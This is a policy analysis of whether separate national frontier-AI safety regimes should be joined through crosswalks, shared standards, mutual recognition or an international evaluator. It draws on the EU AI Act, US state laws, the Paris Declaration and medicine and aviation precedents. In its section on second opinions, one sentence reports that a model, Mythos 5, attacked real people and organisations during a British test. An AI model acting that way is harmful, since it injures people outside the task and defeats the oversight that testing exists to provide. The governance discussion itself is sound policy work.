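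The best-known cases fit GovAI's finding that safety rules were rarely the obstacle. Google postponed its chatbot Bard after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns, according to CEPA. In June 2026 Apple announced that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to European iPhones and iPads that year. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and said that regulators had rejected all its proposals. Identical safety tests in every country would not solve either problem.

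Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but Britain had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Laws with nearly the same text can therefore affect companies differently, and this could also be true of the three American state laws.

GovAI found no European delay for 89% of language model releases. Europeans had to wait for the highest-ranked model only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although developers could build on the model from the first day. Euronews (2025) put the usual European delay for major technology products at three to five months, which may be right for phones and apps.

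In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. American security policy has since become the more likely obstacle, as the June export directive showed. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Companies also choose to hold models back, as OpenAI did in September over its own safety concerns (Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026)).

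Delays aren't always harmful, either. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists several, including an 18-month wait for Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp and Instagram, but also reports civil society groups' reply that safety should come first. If a product is illegal or unsafe, the rule is meant to keep it off the market until the company fixes it.

### What small firms report

The App Association (ACT), a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. Six in ten of the European and British firms reported delayed access to frontier models, and 58% of the developers among them said regulation had delayed their launches. In the United States, 44% of developers reported delays tied to regulation.

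GovAI's 11% and the survey's 60% can both be right, because one late model can affect thousands of firms. The survey also records what firms believe, and its questions about regulation weren't limited to safety law. For example, one European developer quoted by the association complains about Apple features that competition law held up.

The association's financial figures are much weaker. It calculates that a three-month delay costs a typical firm $78,000 in lost savings. According to its published method, it multiplies a quarter of the firm's $1.75 million in yearly operating costs by factors such as the share of firms facing delays, but it leaves out the percentage of costs that AI saves. The European and British firms reported a median saving of 8.9%, and including that would reduce the loss to about $7,000.

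### Scarce evaluators and large firms

Separate regimes may also compete for the same few evaluators. As METR explains, the EU code calls for outside evaluators to assess each new frontier model, and to reassess a developer's most capable models at least every six months. At the recommended 20 business days per evaluation, one team could complete about 12 a year. If eight developers each released three models a year, and each model needed separate teams for weapons, hacking and loss of control, that would be 72 evaluations, enough to occupy six teams full-time, not counting repeat evaluations.

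Six teams is manageable, but developers and government institutes want to hire the same specialists. The yearly Illinois audit, which covers only procedure, will slightly increase demand from 2028. A shortage could directly reduce safety, since the EU code excuses a developer that has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

Large companies can absorb these costs more easily. The Future Society estimates that compliance takes up about 19 times as large a share of the budget for a 10²⁴ model as for a 10²⁶ model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a global firm's spending on compliance becomes a barrier to competitors. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the EU code's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies, which offers less reassurance to smaller ones.

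Thresholds limit this effect. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below the EU's compute threshold, and most American state duties start at $500 million in revenue. A small firm that trains a very large model is most at risk, because the EU has no revenue condition, although its code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. Large firms don't always find other laws easy to comply with. Meta had the worst record in GovAI's data, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU.

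### Can a developer escape to a lenient country?

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to operate to avoid strict rules. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes open letters in which executives warned that the AI Act could drive companies out of Europe. Within the EU, member states run "sandboxes" in which companies develop AI under a regulator's supervision, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that some developers may prefer the sandbox that seems least strict. Both concerns are predictions, and neither source counts companies that have moved.

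A frontier developer in Paris would gain little by moving to Texas unless it also gave up European customers, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever its offices are. Withholding a product from a market is the more realistic form of arbitrage. TechRepublic reported that Meta kept its Llama 4 models out of Europe when it released them elsewhere. GovAI's figures suggest that this practice has become rarer.

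A developer can also avoid duties without relocating, by using a model only in-house or by staying below a compute threshold. These gaps exist within individual laws, so a single global law with the same definitions would have them too.

### Second opinions and legal experiments

The safety argument for having several regimes starts from the fact that evaluators make mistakes. The strongest single example of what another evaluator can add is an accident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during a British test.

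No study has measured how often a second evaluator catches something the first missed. The benefit of a second evaluator also does not depend on having several laws, because British testing is voluntary and one law could require two independent evaluations.

Separate laws protect against political change. After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the EU's duties still took effect as planned and California passed its own law. If the whole world had relied on the American order, revoking it would have left developers with no binding safety duties.

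Defenders also say jurisdictions learn from each other. CSIS describes the American states as test beds, where the strictest proposals failed and modest ones became law. California's failed SB 1047 included a power to shut models down, but none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York did. California's legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before passing the bill.

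This shows what a legislature will accept, which is useful to Congress, but not which rules prevent harm. Companies also influenced the outcome by lobbying. A proper comparison would need similar developers under different laws, but California, New York and Illinois regulate the same few companies. If Illinois's audits make Anthropic or Google more careful, that company will be more careful in California too, so California can't serve as a control group. Researchers could still compare the companies' conduct before and after 2028, or look at what the auditors find.

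### The Brussels effect

In legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect, EU rules spread because global companies also follow them outside Europe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the mechanism, in which a company facing many regimes complies with the strictest, then lobbies for the others to match it. If this works for frontier AI, fragmentation does less harm than the number of laws suggests, and people outside Europe get some of the benefit of European rules.

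Safety testing fits the theory fairly well. A developer that finds and fixes a dangerous ability because of the EU code will normally release the improved model everywhere, since keeping a less safe version for other markets would mean extra work. Product features are different because they can be switched off by region, as Apple can do with Siri AI on European iPhones. Reports don't spread automatically either. An American cannot read the model report a company sends to the AI Office.

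It is harder to show that EU rules caused companies to adopt their safety practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and the first policy appeared in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's duties applied. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched the draft code's safety measures to existing documents from more than a dozen companies. Leading developers were therefore already following at least some of the code's measures. Including those measures in the code still has value, because a company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a legal duty.

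Compliance is also incomplete in Europe. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 were missing, about a third of the total. This duty concerns transparency, not safety testing, but the missing summaries suggest that a strict rule may not change conduct everywhere as soon as it applies.

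The spread of a rule also doesn't prove that it is good. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that Bradford's description of how rules spread has turned into a claim that Europe ought to set them. A company may follow European law everywhere because running two systems would be more expensive, but people in Brazil or Kenya never voted for that law.

The Brussels effect also weakens the argument that a patchwork lets jurisdictions test different rules. If companies follow the strictest rule worldwide, other jurisdictions have little room to experiment, and a mistake in that rule affects everyone.

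### What trade and climate treaties suggest

Researchers studied the choice between centralised and fragmented governance in other fields long before frontier AI laws existed. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. It uses the term "regime complex" for three or more international regimes that deal with the same issue, share some members and may interfere with each other.

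Their clearest example of harm comes from environmental treaties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with HFCs. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty worsened global warming, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. A single environmental body might have noticed the conflict sooner. Attending and staffing separate institutions also costs more, which keeps poorer states and civil society groups away.

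Centralisation also has drawbacks, including delay. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

A central body also has to choose between wide membership and demanding rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. A global AI testing treaty would face the same problem, because the countries with the most advanced developers have the most to lose from strict rules. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", since it may block better efforts while achieving little.

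The EU's rules for high-risk systems are a small-scale example of that risk. One law applied to 27 countries, so the late technical standards were a problem for all of them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments that postponed the rules "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and the delay leaves them in place.

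Some scholars are more optimistic about decentralisation. In the "polycentric" approach associated with the economist Elinor Ostrom, many centres of authority try different policies at different scales and copy what works. Cihon and colleagues doubt that this happens reliably. The trade system eventually consolidated into the World Trade Organization, but only after decades in which states often chose whichever forum suited them.

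Recent work gives further reason to doubt that governments will converge on the rules that work best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats regulatory regimes as competing products and predicts that developing economies will choose between them more on the cost of adoption than on the quality of the rights they offer. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes "strategic fragmentation", in which governments keep separate rules to serve national goals even though global coordination suffers.

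### Who wants a single set of rules?

Leading developers mostly want one national law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had written much of this into law in August 2025. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* finds that large technology companies have conflicting incentives, which makes sense if common rules would lower their costs but also help their rivals.

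European start-ups object mainly to overlapping rules. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) criticises duplicate documents and assessments, and inconsistent enforcement between member states. Most of the Forum's members' problems come from digital law as a whole, so harmonising frontier safety tests would do little for them.

Safety organisations disagree more about how strong regimes should be than about how many there should be. ARI considers AI too consequential for a laissez-faire approach. The Future Society cited its low cost estimate in recommending stricter binding rules. A group with these priorities could support one strong law or several, but would have reason to oppose a single weak one. This is why federal preemption of state laws worries many of these organisations.

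Governments tend to favour uniform rules within their own borders. CSIS notes that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 called for overriding burdensome state AI laws, while the administration resists common rules abroad. The European Commission said its simplification proposals could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, a figure that covers digital rules in general (European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025)). The Commission also wanted the AI Office to take over supervision of AI on very large platforms to make enforcement more coherent.

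### When each side is right

Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether a regime complex's rules conflict, whether its members coordinate, and whether it fills gaps by itself. The case against fragmentation is strongest where rules conflict, but frontier rules have rarely conflicted so far. The case is also strong where every authority insists on its own full evaluation, where the rules reach small firms, or where evaluators are so scarce that testing one model twice leaves another untested.

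Defenders of a patchwork are right when evaluators use different methods and share their findings. Ten institutes that run the same exercises and keep the results secret add cost but little safety. Similarly, legal experiments are useful only if the laws differ and somebody records what happens under each.

The record on coordination is mixed. American states copied each other's definitions, and national institutes wrote joint guidance, but the United States stayed out of the Paris Declaration. The patchwork has done worst at filling gaps, especially for models that companies use only in-house. A developer that complains of too many rules and a safety group that complains of too few can therefore be describing the same model at different stages.

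## Could common standards or mutual recognition join the regimes?

Common standards could make safety tests easier to compare within a few years, but mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test as its own, will take much longer. As of early December 2026, no government has agreed to accept another's test of a frontier model, and no international body tests such models. The most ambitious recent step is the Paris Declaration of 9 November, whose signatories promised a common evaluation framework and a public repository of results. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

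Governments could join their regimes in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What governments agree on | What exists in December 2026 | What a developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Which parts of two documents correspond | US–Japan crosswalks of general AI guidance | Every test and report |
| Shared technical standard | How to run, score or record a test | ISO/IEC management standards; the International Network's first guidance | A test for each authority that wants one, using the same method |
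| Mutual recognition | That one authority's test counts for another | Nothing for frontier models | One test, plus whatever it leaves out |
| International evaluator | That one body tests for everybody | Proposals | One test |

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that shows which passages of two documents correspond. In 2024, American and Japanese officials published two crosswalks between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. The first dealt with terminology and the second with content. NIST had done a similar exercise with Singapore in 2023.

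Suppose that under one guide, a company should record a system's known weaknesses, and under another, it should tell users about them. A crosswalk would match the two passages, and the company could write one description for both, but it would still have to tell its users about the weaknesses.

Two agencies can write a crosswalk without new legislation or agreement on how much risk is acceptable, which is probably why crosswalks came first. But the American and Japanese guides cover AI in general and don't specify tests for frontier models. A frontier developer would gain more from an official crosswalk between the EU code, the American state laws and the Hiroshima questionnaire. METR, CSIS and the Future of Life Institute have each compared some of the relevant texts, but no regulator has to accept their comparisons.

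### International standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. Accredited auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The standard applies to the organisation, not its models, so a company that followed its own process could be correctly certified and still release a model that helps novices make a weapon.

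The committee also works on methods for testing AI, which would be more useful for comparing models. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, and by then developers will have replaced the models it was designed for.

An international standard doesn't automatically satisfy local law either. European standards bodies can adopt ISO/IEC texts, but they are writing their own quality-management standard for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 centres on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that some participants at a July policy dialogue counted the approval of a first European standard among the summer's "wins".

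Companies can standardise quickly when incompatible products cost them money. Tom Wheeler points out in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that AI companies are already working on common ways for models to connect to outside tools and for agents to communicate. The companies have less commercial reason to care whether two institutes score a hacking test the same way.

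### The International Network

The International Network is the main group working on common test methods. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024, aiming for "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance", according to the mission statement in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published.

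The Network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members dropped the word "safety" in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became the coordinator (MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025)). The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a new focus on long-term priorities. The change may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, since it had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The new name is arguably more accurate, because the Network develops ways to measure models and does not decide whether they are safe.

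Apart from three joint testing exercises, the Network's main product is its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators. According to AISI, it covers the steps from choosing an objective and a benchmark to keeping logs and fixing common faults. Members also published papers on questions the guidance leaves open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should disclose. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

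None of this is binding on members, and China does not belong to the Network. But the United States and the EU both belong, so CAISI and the AI Office can work together on methods even while their governments disagree about regulation.

The guidance could also gain legal weight without a new agreement if the AI Office treated it as evidence of the "state of the art" that evaluations under the AI Act must reflect. A developer that ignored it would then have to explain why its own method was as good.

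### What the Paris signatories promised

On 21 September, before the Paris Declaration, leaders from more than twenty countries, not including France, called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued this "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". A Finnish minister later said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

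Seven weeks after the call, President Macron hosted his own meeting at the Élysée Palace. The signatories of the resulting declaration cited the call as part of the groundwork and made four promises about evaluation:

- to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods;
- to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that others can compare them;
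- to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results;
- to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with credible and independent third-party evaluation.

The reference to standards that authorities "recognise" leaves room for mutual recognition, because one country could accept another's standard. The repository could help sooner. If a British team published its token budget, its scaffold and the result of every attempt, a Canadian team could see why its own score for the same model differed. A single percentage in a standard format would be much less useful.

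In the text that the Government of the Netherlands published, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. Under this wording, a company that admits few outside evaluators could argue that it already does enough.

Developers committed more firmly to having mechanisms that can shut down any model within their control, including during training and in-house use. Most regimes barely cover those stages, which makes this one of the more valuable parts of the declaration, although nobody has to check that the mechanisms work.

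The signatories saw value in classifying serious incidents the same way and warning each other quickly, but they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. They set no deadline for the framework or the repository and put no organisation in charge of either. The International Network is the obvious candidate, since the declaration recognises its role in making results comparable, but only four of its ten members appear on the longest list of signatories.

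### Who signed

The official lists of signatories differ. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, and said the declaration remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, names nine governments and nine companies.

| | On both lists | Only on the Dutch list | Only on the Canadian list |
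|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | None |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | None | Sakana AI |

The Dutch list is later, so nine governments is the best current count. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom probably joined after Canada published its list. Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list is harder to explain, because a declaration collecting endorsements should not lose any. The Canadian list also has four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

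Japan's position is the least certain. Ziegler reported on 11 November, after the Dutch list appeared, that Prime Minister Takaichi had not signed. Ziegler may have relied on the first list, which the press was still using the previous evening. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* describes her remarks by video link but does not mention a signature.

The wording also varies slightly in the list of areas where the signatories wanted immediate results. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification, which most of the voluntary schemes lack.

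US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither official list. CAISI is therefore not committed to publishing its findings in the common format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did commit to this, so readers may get comparable results from some American companies but not from the American government.

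### Does the declaration lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. None of the signatories appears to have answered CeSIA publicly. The closest to a reply is Macron's account of the meeting, in which he said he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent public evaluation, sharing alerts and developers' responsibility.

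CeSIA is right about the legal form. A signatory that publishes nothing faces no penalty, and two companies could follow the common framework and still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release. Penalties matter less for the repository. Governments can publish their own institutes' results without forcing anyone to act, so the signatories will have little excuse if the repository is still empty a year from now.

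Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, which the Paris signatories could not bring in. But it works by consensus, so including them may require a much weaker text. Britain might do better to propose something narrow, such as a common incident form, than to ask the G20 to adopt the whole declaration.

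### What recognition would require

Mutual recognition works best when both authorities require a test. The EU requires one for frontier models, but the US government does not. Under a transatlantic agreement, the AI Office could accept a CAISI result as part of a developer's European evaluation, but there would be no compulsory US test for a European result to replace. South Korea would be a better match for the EU because it requires developers to assess risks. Japan would be too if its working group's outline becomes law. The EU and Japan have accepted some of each other's product certificates since 2002.

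The AI Act already lets the EU authorise foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. The Act has no equivalent for frontier models.

Joint testing is the closest governments have come to mutual recognition. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published joint reports. Joint testing lets each team check the other's methods, whereas mutual recognition requires a team to rely on work it did not see.

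### Medicines

Drug regulation shows how countries can use the same evidence and still make their own decisions. Many countries tightened their drug-testing laws in the 1960s after the thalidomide disaster, and companies often had to repeat similar studies for each market. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to agree on common requirements.

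One of their disagreements was over how long to test drugs on animals other than rodents. American regulators wanted twelve months and European ones accepted six. In 1998, after reviewing drugs for which the longer studies had found something new, they settled on nine months, although Europe still accepted six.

The ICH took ten years to agree on a common format for applications, and Europe and Japan made it compulsory in 2003. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a drug, and can ask for a "bridging study", a smaller additial trial, if it has reason to think the drug will work differently in its population.

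Even recognising each other's inspections of medicine factories took the EU and the United States 21 years, though both had experienced regulators and the factories were fairly similar. They signed an agreement in 1998, but the part on medicines did not work as planned, and they revised it in 2017. American officials then assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member states one by one, and finished in 2019.

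### Aircraft and security products

Aviation authorities go further and rely on one another's decisions. Under an agreement that the EU and the United States signed in 2008 and brought into force in 2011, the authority in the country that designed an aircraft does most of the certification. The other authority then validates the result, concentrating on new features and differences between the two sets of rules. Both sides could build on common minimum standards under a 1944 convention and decades of earlier bilateral agreements.

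Mutual recognition can spread one authority's mistake to others, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. European officials had relied partly on American certification of the aircraft. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, they carried out their own review and cleared the aircraft to fly again about two months after the Americans did. They could do this because they had kept enough expertise and the legal power to conduct their own review. A country that closed its AI institute because it trusted CAISI would lose that protection.

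A third precedent, closer to AI, is the Common Criteria arrangement, which began in 1998. About thirty countries recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards, though some only accept certificates and do not issue them. Since a revision in 2014, members have recognised mostly the less demanding levels of evaluation, along with tests against requirements that they wrote together. They can also refuse recognition on national security grounds. Friendly governments that will not accept each other's most demanding firewall tests will probably be at least as cautious about tests of AI models capable of cyberattacks.

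### What AI tests still lack

Aviation authorities can rely on each other's verdicts partly because they agree on what is safe enough. Their rule of thumb is that the most serious failures of a large aircraft's systems should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no agreed figure like this. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, and evaluators cannot yet estimate the chance of a disaster nearly that precisely.

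Regulators of medicines and aircraft also have decades of accident investigations and past cases to learn from. Medicines regulators could settle on nine months of animal testing because they knew what longer studies had found. Compulsory incident reporting for frontier models is just beginning, and no regulator has a comparable record of models that passed a short test but failed a longer one.

AI models also change faster than aircraft. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, and its manufacturer needs approval for major changes, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. An agreement that covered a particular test would soon be out of date, so governments would have to recognise evaluators as competent and let them change their tests.

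For these reasons the ICH is a better guide than aviation, at least for now. Governments could accept one another's test data but make their own judgements about risk. This would work best for positive findings. Suppose CAISI gave a model 40 hacking exercises with a limit of 10 million tokens and the model solved 26. If the AI Office preferred a limit of 100 million, a European evaluator could accept the 26 successes, which would also count under the higher limit, and rerun only the 14 failures. The rerun would be the AI equivalent of a bridging study, but this approach would save less than 65% of the work because the remaining exercises are the hardest and take the longest.

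The authorities would first need to agree that CAISI would hand over the logs of each attempt, identify the exact version of the model and state whether its safeguards were on. Most of these conditions are broadly consistent with the Network's guidance, so the technical part of such an agreement looks achievable.

The regimes would also need to agree on who counts as an evaluator. A letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), offers a starting point. It responds to calls by the heads of several AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Under the letter's conditions, an AI company could not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would keep editorial control and disclose how much access they had.

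Those conditions still allow a developer to choose and pay its evaluator. But the signatories also want each company to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder for the company to rely on one lenient report. If the AI Office and other authorities adopted the same conditions, they could accept reports from the same evaluators without recognising each other's laws.

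### Secrecy

Publishing everything would ruin some of the tests, because developers could train on any hacking exercises in the public repository. Some material would also help criminals directly. The Canadian institute's paper recommends explaining an evaluation's purpose and method openly while withholding dangerous biological or cyber data and details of how testers got around safeguards.

The signatories limited their promise to "non-sensitive" findings but did not define the term, so a government could withhold embarrassing results as easily as dangerous ones. Two levels of access would help, with summaries for the public and full logs for other institutes. Participants in the Brookings dialogue suggested a similar distinction for companies' disclosures about their risk management.

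Mutual recognition is harder for classified tests. The NSA could share its hacking benchmark with close intelligence allies such as Australia, Britain and Canada, which all belong to the International Network. It would be less likely to share the benchmark with the AI Office, whose staff answer to 27 member states. Recognizing classified tests could therefore mean that some Network members see the evidence while others have to take it on trust.

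### Rivalry

The United States has made clear that it opposes multilateral agreements that might undermine its industrial advantage, according to Tech Policy Press' *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off*. It prefers to build coalitions around its own technology. By the end of June 2026, 24 signatories, including the EU, had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

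Neither group tests models. Participants in the Brookings dialogue doubted that either had much to offer yet, but worried that the two together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. They also thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. A developer that sold agents in both markets might then have to build and test two versions.

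Many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, which gives Washington some leverage. It could offer access to countries that accept American tests, but recognition would then go in one direction only. That would reduce duplication for American developers, but the accepting countries would have little say over what the tests cover.

American and Chinese officials may find it easier to cooperate on a single problem. Dialogue participants mentioned responding to incidents involving open-weight models and reporting systemic risks in finance. Both governments have an interest in learning quickly if criminals are using a downloadable model against banks, whoever built the model.

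### Countries with little capacity

Mutual recognition assumes that each side produces results the other can accept. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, but it has no institute in the Network and is unlikely to test frontier models itself soon. It could rely on foreign results without offering any in return, like the Common Criteria members that accept certificates but don't issue them. Britain's medicines regulator has similarly relied on approvals by selected foreign regulators since 2024.

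One-way reliance on another country's evaluations takes few resources and needs no treaty. Sierra Leone's government could use a British finding that a model can attack networks, because the attack would work much the same way anywhere. It would still need its own tests in Krio.

### A single international evaluator

A single evaluator would reduce duplication the most and give every country access to the same results. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But nuclear inspectors can count and seal physical material, whereas a company can copy or change a model within hours of an inspection.

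In June 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made the more modest proposal to G7 leaders of a "US-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. The body would apparently write standards and leave the testing to others. Google DeepMind did not sign the Paris Declaration five months later, so its support for common standards may depend on who leads the work.

Wheeler wants governments to accept the offer, provided that civil society and governments take part and the result is enforceable. His models come from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and blacklists countries that fail to follow them. National regulators enforce the Basel Committee's rules on bank capital. Central bankers founded that committee in 1974, not after the 2008 crisis as Brookings says, so it had more than thirty years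 of practice before it wrote its post-crisis rules.

Both bodies leave enforcement to national governments or market pressure, which makes them easier to accept than a world regulator. They still need the main financial centres to take part. An AI standards body without the United States would lack most of the leading developers, and one under American leadership would struggle to attract China.

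An international evaluator that ran its own tests would have a more immediate problem getting access to models with their safeguards off. The export directive of June 2026 showed that the US government is prepared to stop foreigners from using even the released version. Such an evaluator would also remove the protection of a second opinion.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a way around part of this problem. An international organisation would certify each country's AI regulation and leave individual companies to national regulators, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Without handling any models, its auditors could check whether CAISI or the AI Office employs competent people, keeps proper records and acts on bad results. Governments could then refuse to trade in AI products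 from countries that failed the audit. The United States would have to let foreigners examine its testing. It might allow this for CAISI's unclassified work, but very probably not for the NSA's benchmark.
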